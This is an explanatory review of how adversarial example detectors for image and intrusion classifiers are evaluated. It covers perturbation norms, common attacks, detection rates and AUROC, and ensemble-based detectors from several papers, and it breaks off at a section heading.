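# Evaluating Adversarial Example Detectors: Ensembles, Settings and Why Robustness Figures Differ

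## Adversarial examples, detectors and the basic measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since produced them for speech recognition, text and medical imaging. One response is to harden the classifier so that it still labels these inputs correctly. Another is to screen inputs first with a detector, a test that tries to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary (benign) ones and reject the adversarial ones.

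Most experiments on detectors use a few public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### How large a change counts as small

Write x for the original input, y for its correct class, f for the classifier and x′ for the changed input. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y  and  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

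The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature:

l∞:  ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

l2:  ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Here i runs over all the pixel values in the image. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker limited to an l∞ norm of ε may change every pixel value by up to ε. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so a big change to a few pixels can be as large in l2 norm as a faint change to all of them.

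Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. On the rescaled range, an l∞ budget of ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) lets each value change by at most 8 of the original steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this budget on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but wrote it as ε = 8 because they used the 0 to 255 scale.

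Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an l2 distance of only 1, but the change is more than thirty times an l∞ budget of 8/255. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues objected to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the scale can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

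*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the harm done by such faint changes to simple addition. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum increases by ε × m × n. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the increase is almost 10, although each input changes by only about 3% of its range.

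### The attacks that later results refer to

Most attacks rely on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its output gets further from the correct answer, and on the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on that loss. Five names recur:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
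- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of the same kind, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier prefer a wrong class, by a margin that the attacker can set.
- DeepFool pretends that flat boundaries separate the classes, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips.
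- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs four attacks with fixed settings and takes the worst result for each image.

FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while CW and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. A detector can therefore receive quite different inputs depending on the attack. DeepFool tends to leave an image just across the boundary between two classes, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss and often moves the image well inside the wrong class.

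### A detector is a score and a threshold

A detector defends one particular model, called the protected classifier. It computes a number for each input, called the detector score, and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Feature Squeezing, an early and widely used detector, is a simple example. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) describes how it classifies each image twice, once unchanged and once after reducing the number of colours and smoothing the image. The score is the distance between the two predictions. The predictions should nearly agree on a benign image, so a large distance suggests the image may be adversarial.

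Rejecting an input is different from classifying it correctly. Given an adversarially altered picture of a cat, a hardened classifier should still answer "cat". A detector that catches the same picture gives no answer, so the surrounding system has to handle the missing classification. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) describes a system that picks a class with each of two similarity measures. If the two agree, it returns that class. Otherwise, it flags an attack and abstains.

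An attacked input can end in one of three ways: the detector rejects it, the detector passes it and the classifier labels it correctly, or the detector passes it and the classifier mislabels it. The attacker succeeds only in the third case, so some papers report robust accuracy with detection, which counts the first two as successes for the defender. But rejecting a benign input is a loss for the defender, because the classifier might well have labelled it correctly.

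### Reading the rates: a small example

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten benign inputs and ten adversarial examples, with higher scores meaning more suspicious:

Benign: 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52, 0.71

Adversarial: 0.15, 0.34, 0.45, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.75, 0.82, 0.90, 0.96

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector wrongly rejects one benign input (0.71) and correctly rejects seven adversarial ones. Moving the threshold changes both rates at once:

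| Reject scores above | Benign inputs rejected | FPR | Adversarial examples rejected | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 0.55 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 0.33 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

All three rows describe the same detector. It can reach a TPR of 90%, but only by rejecting three in ten benign inputs, so a TPR is nearly meaningless without its FPR. The detector in *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) had the highest average TPR in its comparison, 95.70%, but it also raised more false alarms than most of the others. A common remedy is to fix the FPR in advance. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for instance, set their detector's thresholds so that it rejected 10% of clean images.

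The AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 85 of the 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guessed at random would get about 0.5, and one that separated the two groups perfectly would get 1.

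Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one, and the average can hide how the detector performs at that threshold. If the benign input that scored 0.71 had scored 0.99, the AUROC would fall only from 0.85 to 0.81. But at a threshold that allows no false alarms, the detector would go from catching 40% of the adversarial examples to catching none.

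### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

Supervised detectors are also trained on adversarial examples, while unsupervised detectors, such as Feature Squeezing, are trained only on clean inputs and flag inputs that deviate from them as suspect.

Supervised detectors usually score better in published comparisons, but these comparisons often overstate how well they would do against a real attacker. According to *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), researchers generally use the same single algorithm and loss function to create the adversarial examples for both training and testing. A real attacker could use a different algorithm. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) compares the two settings for LID, a well-known detector that looks at how an input's neighbours lie around it inside the network. LID's AUROC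 was 0.835 in the supervised setting and 0.776 in the unsupervised one.

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, showed the problem on a toy example in two dimensions. They trained a small classifier to separate two clouds of points and attacked it with PGD, using two objectives. One objective pushed points into the wrong class's region, and the other pushed them towards the region where the classifier was least certain. A detector trained on the first kind of attack fell from 71% to 62% accuracy when tested on the second kind. A detector trained on the second kind fell from 87% to 63% when tested on the first. The sizes of these drops do not carry over to images, but the mechanism plausibly does, since it does not depend on the inputs being simple.

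### Support models, transfer and the attacker's knowledge

Some detectors compare or combine the protected classifier's output with that of one or more additional classifiers. Each additional classifier is a support model, which papers also call a surrogate, auxiliary or committee model. How much a support model helps depends heavily on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another as well.

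Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, but far from always, and how often depends on the pair of models. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD examples to make it more robust. Seven-step PGD aimed directly at this network cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made using an independently trained copy and 86.0% on examples made using a version trained only on clean images.

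Attackers also differ in what they know, and the terms for this are confusing because they cover two separate things. The first is knowledge of the protected classifier. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the model's design, and so builds a substitute model and relies on adversarial examples that fool it also fooling the protected classifier.

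The second is knowledge of the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a detector exists, one with limited knowledge knows its type, and one with perfect knowledge knows its full configuration. An attack is oblivious if it ignores the detector and adaptive if it is designed to beat the classifier and detector together. A "white-box" result can therefore come from an attacker who knew every weight in the classifier but did not know that the detector existed.

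### Why a single figure is not enough

Li and Shoukry compared their own detector with two older ones, Feature Squeezing and MagNet, on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 2/255. Feature Squeezing detected 100% of the PGD examples, 5% of the FGSM examples and 14% of the CW examples. MagNet, an unsupervised detector that checks how well a trained network can reconstruct the input, detected 0%, 55% and 72% respectively. Averaged over the three attacks, Feature Squeezing detected about 40% and MagNet about 42%. A test on PGD alone would make Feature Squeezing look perfect and MagNet useless, while a test on CW alone would rank MagNet higher.

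These figures for rival methods come from a paper that proposes a new one, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. The comparison also omits clean accuracy and false positive rates for the two older detectors, so readers can't tell how many benign images Feature Squeezing rejected to reach its 100%. It tested only one budget, one dataset and one level of attacker knowledge. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of attacks" applies only to a particular combination of attack, norm, budget, dataset, threshold and attacker, and depends on what counts as a catch. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a second detector with a figure of 80% is worse or only faced a harder test.

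## How detectors built from several classifiers work

Detectors that use several models work in one of two ways. Some compare the models' predictions and reject an input when they disagree. Others collect several scores for each input and train another model to recognize combinations that suggest an attack. The second approach can pick up subtler patterns, but how well it works depends on that model's training data.

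### The disagreement rule and its arithmetic

Suppose a protected classifier and three support models classify the same image. Under the strictest rule, the system returns the protected classifier's answer if all three support models give the same class, and otherwise rejects the image.

An adversarial example gets past this rule only if it transfers to all three support models, and it has to push them all to the same wrong class. If the protected classifier answers "dog" and a support model answers "frog", both may be wrong, but they still disagree and the detector catches the example. Suppose that each support model has a 0.4 chance of making the matching error. If the models fail independently, the chance that all three make it is

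0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064,

so the detector misses 6.4% of attacks. But if the models share the same weaknesses, an example that fools one of them fools the other two as well. The detector then misses 40%, and two of its three support models add nothing.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on whether the support models disagree with the protected classifier on the same images. Suppose each of three support models disagrees with it on 5% of benign images, and the detector flags an image when at least one of them disagrees. If the disagreements are independent, the FPR is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. It falls to 5% if all three models disagree on the same difficult images.

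A detector can also demand more than one disagreement before it rejects an image. The table compares three such rules under the same assumptions:

| Reject when | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, failing together | FPR, independent | FPR, failing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three disagrees | 6.4% | 40% | 14.3% | 5% |
| A majority (two or more) disagree | 35.2% | 40% | 0.7% | 5% |
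| All three disagree | 78.4% | 40% | 0.01% | 5% |

With independent models, the majority rule catches slightly more attacks than a single support model (65% against 60%) and cuts the FPR from 5% to 0.7%. The unanimous rule almost never rejects a benign image, but it misses more than three quarters of attacks. The choice of rule makes no difference if the models always make the same errors.

Real models will usually fall between the two extremes. Suppose the models fail independently on half of the adversarial examples and together on the other half. The "any" rule would then miss about 23% of attacks, more than three times the figure for full independence. A designer who assumes independence can therefore badly underestimate the miss rate even when the models share only some of their weaknesses.

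Adding support models has limited benefit because it also raises the FPR. With k independent models, the "any" rule misses 0.4ᵏ of attacks but rejects 1 − 0.95ᵏ of benign images. Five models would miss 1% of attacks, at an FPR of 23%. Keeping the FPR at 5% with three models would require each to disagree with the protected classifier on at most 1.7% of benign images.

### Getting models to fail separately

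One way to make the models fail separately is to use different kinds of model. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, protected a convolutional neural network, the standard type of network for images, with up to five much simpler classifiers:

- k-nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar training examples
- a decision tree, which applies a sequence of simple tests
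- naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence for a class
- logistic regression, which adds up weighted features
- a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples on either side

Their idea was that a small change tailored to a deep network would affect these shallow models differently.

The shallow support models were trained on the protected network's own predictions instead of the correct labels. Ideally, they imitate even its mistakes on benign images, so those mistakes need not cause false alarms.

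Feldsar and colleagues tried three kinds of input for the support models: raw pixels, a summary of the directions of edges in the image, and activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. On CIFAR-10, the shallow support models were too inaccurate with pixels or edges, so the researchers used only the activations that feed the network's last layer. This makes the support models much less independent, because the attack has already altered the activations they receive. The researchers assumed that some useful evidence would survive, since attacks aim to change the final classification and not the activations themselves.

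A designer can also train the models to differ. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks of the same design together. There is no separate protected classifier here, since the five networks both classify images and detect attacks. For a clean image x with correct class y, a version x̃ with random noise added, and N networks, training minimises

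J = −(1/N) Σₙ ln σₙ(x)[y] + λ × A(x̃).

Here σₙ(x) is the list of class probabilities that network n produces, and σₙ(x)[y] is the probability it gives to the correct class. The first term is therefore small when the networks classify the clean image well. The second term, A(x̃), measures how much they agree on the noisy version. It multiplies two networks' probabilities class by class, adds up the products, and averages the totals over all pairs of networks. The number λ sets how much disagreement on noisy images matters compared with accuracy on clean ones.

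With three classes, two networks that output (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have an agreement of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second network outputs (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, the agreement falls to 0.17. The training favours the second case, even when both networks in the first case were right about the noisy image, because Bagnall and colleagues wanted the networks' decision boundaries to differ. They found that accuracy on clean images was still reasonable.

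The noise is random, so the networks never train on an adversarial example. The method still uses some information about attacks, because Bagnall and colleagues chose the amount of noise partly by checking how well the ensemble detected FGSM examples.

### Measuring how much the models disagree

The simplest option is to compare labels, which Feldsar and colleagues call Prediction Deviation. If a shallow model and the network predict different classes, the shallow model votes to reject the image. There is no threshold to adjust, so a shallow model that disagrees with the network on 8% of benign images votes to reject that 8%. The only ways to reduce these false alarms are to train the shallow model to imitate the network better or to require more votes before rejecting an image.

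Their second strategy, Distance Deviation, compares all the class probabilities. If F(x) is the network's list of probabilities and s(x) the shallow model's, the score is

d(x) = Σ_c |F(x)[c] − s(x)[c]|,

where c runs over the classes. The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if each model is certain of a different class. For outputs of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), it is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4. The shallow model flags the image if the score exceeds its threshold.

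Confidence Drop, the third strategy, flags an image if the shallow model gives its own top class too low a probability. It doesn't compare the models. An attack such as PGD can make the network give the wrong class a probability close to 1, but the shallow model may still give its top class a low probability.

Feldsar and colleagues set each shallow model's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the clean training images. They then chose how many votes would reject an image so that the combined FPR was as close as possible to 5%. This applies the arithmetic from the previous table, with the required number of votes ranging from "any" to "all".

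Bagnall and colleagues compute the detector score from ranks instead of probabilities. Each of their five networks gives rank 0 to the class it considers most likely, rank 1 to the next, and so on. The detector adds up the five ranks for each class, and the smallest total is the score. If all five networks put "dog" first, the score is 0. If three put it first and two put it second, the total for "dog" is 2. The system rejects an image when the score is above a threshold τ, which was 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. For accepted images, it adds up the networks' probabilities and returns the class with the highest total.

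The CIFAR-10 threshold is fairly permissive. If all five networks rank a class second, its total is 5 and the image passes, even though no network ranks that class first. The detector rejects an image only when the networks disagree widely. Even so, it rejected 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that a much stricter threshold would have rejected too many.

A more recent system measures disagreement by variance. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, work on network intrusion detection, where classifiers sort records of network traffic into benign traffic and various kinds of hostile activity. An adversarial example here is a record altered so that the classifiers mislabel it. The records consist of numerical features, 77 in the main dataset, and six quite different classifiers examine each one: a decision tree, three models that combine many trees, a logistic regression and a small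 neural network. With C classes, their disagreement score is

D(x) = (1/C) Σ_c Var(p₁[c], …, p₆[c]),

where pᵢ[c] is the probability that classifier i gives to class c, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose there are seven classes, and three classifiers assign a probability of 1 to a record being benign while the other three assign a probability of 1 to it coming from a botnet. The variance is 0.25 for each of these two classes and 0 for the other five, so D(x) is 0.5/7, or about 0.07. AMDS accepts a record without further checks if the ensemble's confidence is above 0.85 and D(x) is below 0.15. But with six classifiers and seven classes, D(x) is always below 0.15, even if each classifier assigns a probability of 1 to a different class. Unless the cut-off applies to a rescaled version of D(x), every record meets the disagreement condition, and only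 the confidence condition has any effect.

### Attacks that disagreement misses

Different measures of disagreement miss different attacks. The table shows how Feldsar and colleagues' three strategies performed on CIFAR-10, each with its best combination of shallow models. The detection rates cover only adversarial examples that fooled the network.

| Strategy | FPR | CW | DeepFool | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
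|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Deviation | 4.1% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 56.2% | 19.9% |
| Distance Deviation | 5.9% | 68.5% | 68.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence Drop | 7.3% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |

Prediction Deviation misses four in five of the stronger PGD examples, probably because PGD changes the network's activations so much that the shallow models, which take those activations as input, produce the same wrong label. But the shallow models may still give that label a lower probability than the network does. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 1 and the logistic regression gives it 0.75, their labels agree, but the distance between their outputs is 0.5. That exceeds the threshold of 0.39 that Feldsar and colleagues used for the logistic regression.

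CW and DeepFool make much smaller changes. These are more likely to make the models disagree on the label without producing unusual probabilities, which may be why comparing labels works better here. A detector combining Prediction Deviation with Confidence Drop caught 84.7% of the CW examples, 83.3% of the DeepFool examples and all of the PGD examples, at an FPR of 4.7%. The perfect scores on PGD deserve some caution because the budget of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and such large changes may be easier to detect.

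Distance Deviation can also miss images on which the classifiers disagree about the label, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the network gives "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, while a shallow model gives "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.7. Their labels differ, but the distance is only 0.8, below the average MNIST threshold of 0.85, so the image would pass. When Feldsar and colleagues designed an attack to keep the distance small, Distance Deviation caught only 16.8% of the resulting MNIST images, while Prediction Deviation caught 80.2%.

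The method of Bagnall and colleagues has a different pattern of failures. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results and adds a column, calculated from their figures, for the share of all images that the system both accepted and misclassified. The basic iterative method closely resembles PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point.

| Input | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted images | Accepted and misclassified |
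|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.6% | 83.9% | 15% |
| Images with harmless random noise | 39.2% | 83.9% | 10% |
| FGSM, white-box | 99.8% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative method, white-box | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50% |
| DeepFool, white-box | 42.6% | 38.6% | 35% |
| CW, white-box | 68.1% | 6.3% | 30% |
| CW, oblivious | 6.4% | 50.0% | 47% |

The detector raises false alarms on noisy images because its networks were trained to disagree about random noise. It rejected 39% of images whose noise was too faint to do much harm. A camera that produces grainy pictures in poor light could trigger it constantly.

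More than half of the DeepFool images got past the detector. This is not surprising, because the networks had learned to disagree about changes roughly thirty times larger. DeepFool's changes had an average l2 norm of only 0.03, whereas the noise used in training had a typical l2 norm of about 1.

The result of the oblivious CW attack is harder to explain, because an attacker who ignored the defence got more misclassified images past it than one who aimed CW at the ensemble directly. Bagnall and colleagues noted the low detection rate but could not account for it, and called for further analysis. A detector that survives a well-informed attack will not necessarily survive a less informed one, since the informed attack may be badly designed.

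Bagnall and colleagues also tried to fool the ensemble and its detector together. They used the basic iterative method to increase both the classification error and the networks' agreement, so that the networks would settle on the same wrong class. With one weighting of the two goals, the rejection rate fell from 48.8% to 27.1%. But accuracy on the accepted images rose from 2.0% to 32.2%, because the attack was partly optimizing for agreement instead of error. The share of all images that were accepted and misclassified hardly changed, at 49%. When they gave the two goals equal weight, the detector rejected only 7.9% of the images, but the share accepted and misclassified dropped to 37%, so a lower rejection rate doesn't always mean a more successful attack.

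### Learning how to combine several scores

Olukola and Rahimi treat disagreement as one signal among three. The second is entropy, which measures how evenly the ensemble spreads its probability over the classes. The third, an anomaly score, is the Mahalanobis distance from normal traffic. This is a distance that counts a deviation as large if the feature in question rarely varies. After rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1, the system computes

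score = α × entropy + β × disagreement + γ × anomaly,

with weights that add up to 1. Olukola and Rahimi chose the weights that best separated clean records from adversarial ones, so this is a supervised detector, unlike the ensemble of Bagnall and colleagues. They found different weights for different attacks. FGSM, PGD and similar attacks needed most weight on disagreement, while an attack that shifted every feature slightly in the same direction needed most weight on the anomaly score and almost none on disagreement.

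The system therefore has two stages. It first checks whether the anomaly score is above 0.5. If it is, the system then uses weights suited to attacks that shift the overall distribution of the traffic. Otherwise, it uses weights suited to gradient-based attacks such as PGD. Olukola and Rahimi report an average AUROC of 0.942 for this system over seven attacks.

It's hard to know how much to trust that figure. *AMDS* is a preprint, and its design is more informative than its numbers because the results conflict. The text gives an AUROC of 0.971 for the single set of weights meant to cover every attack, but the table comparing the methods gives an average of 0.579. The two-stage system has an AUROC of 0.943 on FGSM, yet it detected only 2.4% of FGSM examples in the robustness tests. Olukola and Rahimi say they set the threshold for an FPR of 10%. A detector with a TPR of 2.4% at that FPR cannot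 have an AUROC above about 0.90, even if it catches everything at higher FPRs. The mismatch may arise partly because the fast first check lets confident records through before the system computes the score.

*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) takes the learned approach further with ENAD, which combines three detectors that examine the hidden layers of a single protected classifier. It uses no support models to classify the image a second time. For each input, ENAD takes the activations at four layers and averages each channel (the output of one filter across the image) into a single number. Each detector then scores each layer, which gives twelve scores.

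The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations lie from those of the nearest class. For a layer with activations h, average activations μ for the class, and covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the activations vary together), the distance is

M = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

A small deviation in an activation that normally varies little can add a lot to the distance. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and each differs from its average by 0.5, the first adds 0.25 to the distance and the second adds 25.

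The second detector is LID, short for local intrinsic dimensionality. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from the input to its k nearest benign neighbours and r_max is the largest of them, then

LID = −( (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_max) )⁻¹.

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. In the second case, the input's neighbours all lie at almost the same distance, and none is very close. This suggests that the input has moved away from the region that normal data occupies, so a high LID is suspicious.

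The third detector is a one-class SVM. It learns only from normal training images, whereas an ordinary SVM learns to separate two classes. It draws a boundary around the images' activations and gives low scores to inputs outside it. Craighero and colleagues first rescale the activations so that directions with little variation count as much as the others. In one test on CW examples, this step alone raised the detector's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.902.

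Finally, a logistic regression turns the twelve scores into a probability that the input is adversarial:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b₁₂s₁₂.

The s values are the scores, and the b values are weights that Craighero and colleagues fitted on labelled examples, including adversarial ones. Suppose there are only three scores, with values of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.4, weights of 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and b₀ = −3. Then z is 1.4 and p is about 0.80, so the detector flags the input. In a vote where a score had to exceed 2.5 to count as suspicious, none of the three would have counted. The logistic regression can add up several moderate signs of attack, and can give a useless score a weight near zero.

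Craighero and colleagues had good reason to expect some benefit from combining detectors, because the individual detectors caught overlapping but different sets of adversarial examples. They tested ENAD on all 24 combinations of two network designs, three datasets and four attacks, and it had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 22. The gains were often small. On CIFAR-10 with CW attacks and the DenseNet design, for example, ENAD reached 0.915, against 0.902 for the one-class SVM alone.

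Those tests used the same kind of attack for fitting and testing. Craighero and colleagues also fitted every detector on FGSM and then tested it on the basic iterative method, DeepFool and CW. ENAD then had the highest AUROC in only 7 of 18 combinations. Its worst result was against the basic iterative method on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. ENAD scored 0.603 there, while the Mahalanobis detector alone scored 0.981. LID scored 0.315, which is worse than guessing, so including it probably lowered ENAD's score. The logistic regression's weights for each score had been fitted on FGSM and did not suit the new attack.

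This mistake cannot occur with a voting rule unless someone uses known attacks to choose which models vote. Feldsar and colleagues trained their shallow models without adversarial examples, but they selected the best combination of models using 300 adversarial images per attack.

### Adding the option to abstain

SFAD (Selective and Feature based Adversarial Detection), which Aldahdooh and colleagues designed, draws on both approaches. It learns how to combine several outputs, using only clean images, and also checks for disagreement. Its other distinctive feature is the selection head, an extra output that estimates whether the model should accept the input or abstain.

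The detector starts with the activations of the protected classifier's last three layers. A small support model transforms each layer's activations in several ways, for example by compressing and reconstructing them or adding a little noise, and then classifies the image again. The transformations are meant to make the features of normal images more distinctive, and so harder for an attacker to imitate.

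Each support model produces a probability for every class. With ten classes, the three models together produce 30 numbers, which are the input to a fourth classifier that Aldahdooh and colleagues call the knowledge transfer classifier. It learns which combinations of these probabilities are typical of clean images. An adversarial example that fools one support model may not fool the others, and the combination would then differ from those typical of clean images.

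All four of these classifiers have a selection head, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. Aldahdooh and colleagues took the training method from SelectiveNet, an earlier design for networks that can decline to answer. It minimises

L = r(f, g) + λ × max(0, c − φ(g))².

Here f is the part of the model that predicts the class and g is the selection head. The coverage φ(g) is the average selection score, roughly the share of images the model accepts. The prediction risk r(f, g) is the average classification loss on accepted images, with each image weighted by its selection score. The target coverage is c, and λ sets the penalty for falling short of it.

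Without the second term, the selection head could make the loss very small by accepting only the easiest images. Suppose four training images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, with c = 0.9 and λ = 32, the values Aldahdooh and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. There are three ways the selection head might treat the difficult fourth image:

| Selection score of the fourth image | Coverage | Prediction risk | Penalty | Total loss |
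|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept fully) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 (reject) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The other three images have a selection score of 1 throughout. Rejecting the difficult image outright adds a penalty larger than the loss it removes, because coverage falls well below the target. Lowering its score to 0.6 reduces the total loss without any penalty. The selection head therefore learns to give lower scores to images the model is likely to get wrong, while still accepting about as many images as the target requires.

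Each classifier also has an auxiliary output, which learns to classify all of the training images without abstaining. The auxiliary loss and the selective loss each make up half of the total loss. The auxiliary output makes the model learn useful features from difficult images that it could otherwise ignore by rejecting them.

When a new image arrives, SFAD rejects it if at least one of the following is true:

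- The knowledge transfer classifier's highest class probability is below a confidence threshold.
- Any of the four selection scores is below its own threshold.
- The knowledge transfer classifier and the protected classifier predict different classes.

Suppose both classifiers in the last condition predict "dog", and the knowledge transfer classifier gives that class a probability of 0.97. The image passes the first and third checks. But if one support model has a selection score of 0.62, below its threshold of 0.80, SFAD still rejects the image. The low score indicates selection uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether to accept the input at all. This can be high even when the model gives one class a high probability.

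SFAD rejects an image that fails any one of its checks, so it follows the "any" rule and its false alarms accumulate in the same way. It has six checks: one on confidence, four on selection scores and one on disagreement. If each independently rejected 2% of benign images, together they would reject more than 11%. The thresholds therefore have to be fairly lenient to keep the overall FPR near the 10% that Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for.

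The selection heads train only on clean images, so they learn which of those are difficult. SFAD relies on adversarial examples looking difficult in a similar way. That is plausible for an image near the boundary between two classes, but less so for one that an attack has moved deep into the wrong class, because its activations can resemble those of an easy, typical image.

The disagreement check has a related weakness, because all of SFAD's support models take their input from the network under attack. If an attack changes that network's last layers enough, every later classifier starts from the same misleading activations, and they come close to all failing together. This fits what Aldahdooh and colleagues found for PGD on CIFAR-10, where the disagreement check caught no more than about 1% of the examples at any budget they tried, leaving the rest to the confidence and selection checks.

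## Which support models are chosen

A useful support model agrees with the protected classifier on benign inputs, since any disagreement there could cause a false alarm. It also must not make the same mistake when an attack fools the protected classifier. These requirements tend to conflict, because the surest way to get agreement on benign inputs is to copy the protected classifier, and a close copy tends to share its weaknesses.

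### Agreement on clean images, different mistakes under attack

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, measured both properties on MNIST. They protected LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a support model that learns in quite a different way. Their triplet network turns each image into a point and learns to place images of the same digit close together. Each training step uses three images: an anchor, a second image of the same digit and a third of a different digit. If d₊ is the distance from the anchor to the second image and d₋ the distance to the third, the loss is

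max(0, α + d₊ − d₋).

The loss is zero when the different digit is farther away than the matching one by at least the margin α. To classify a new image, the researchers compared its point with those of 50 random training images per class and converted the average similarities into probabilities.

Their detector compares the probabilities that LeNet and the triplet network give to LeNet's top class, and flags the image if they differ by 0.4 or more. For example, if LeNet gives an image a 0.95 probability of being a "3" and the triplet network gives it 0.30, the detector flags the image.

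The two networks chose the same class for 91.1% of clean images. Adam and colleagues concluded that false positives were not a major concern, but 91.1% agreement is weak for MNIST, where LeNet alone was right 99% of the time. In a later test, the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of clean images, nearly twice the 5% that Feldsar and colleagues aimed for.

The results under attack were better. Of the FGSM examples made against LeNet, 1,060 fooled the triplet network, but only 70 got past the detector. In most of the other cases, the two networks did not predict the same wrong digit. Matching errors were about fifteen times rarer than errors in general. Published transfer rates usually count any error by the second model, so they can make a support model look much less useful than it is.

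A support model that imitates the protected classifier more closely is not necessarily a better detector. Among the shallow models that Feldsar and colleagues trained on the network's activations, the SVM usually detected attacks best, although it was not the most accurate at imitating the classifier. A support model has to agree with the classifier often enough to keep false alarms down, but agreement alone is not enough to choose between candidates.

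### How many models

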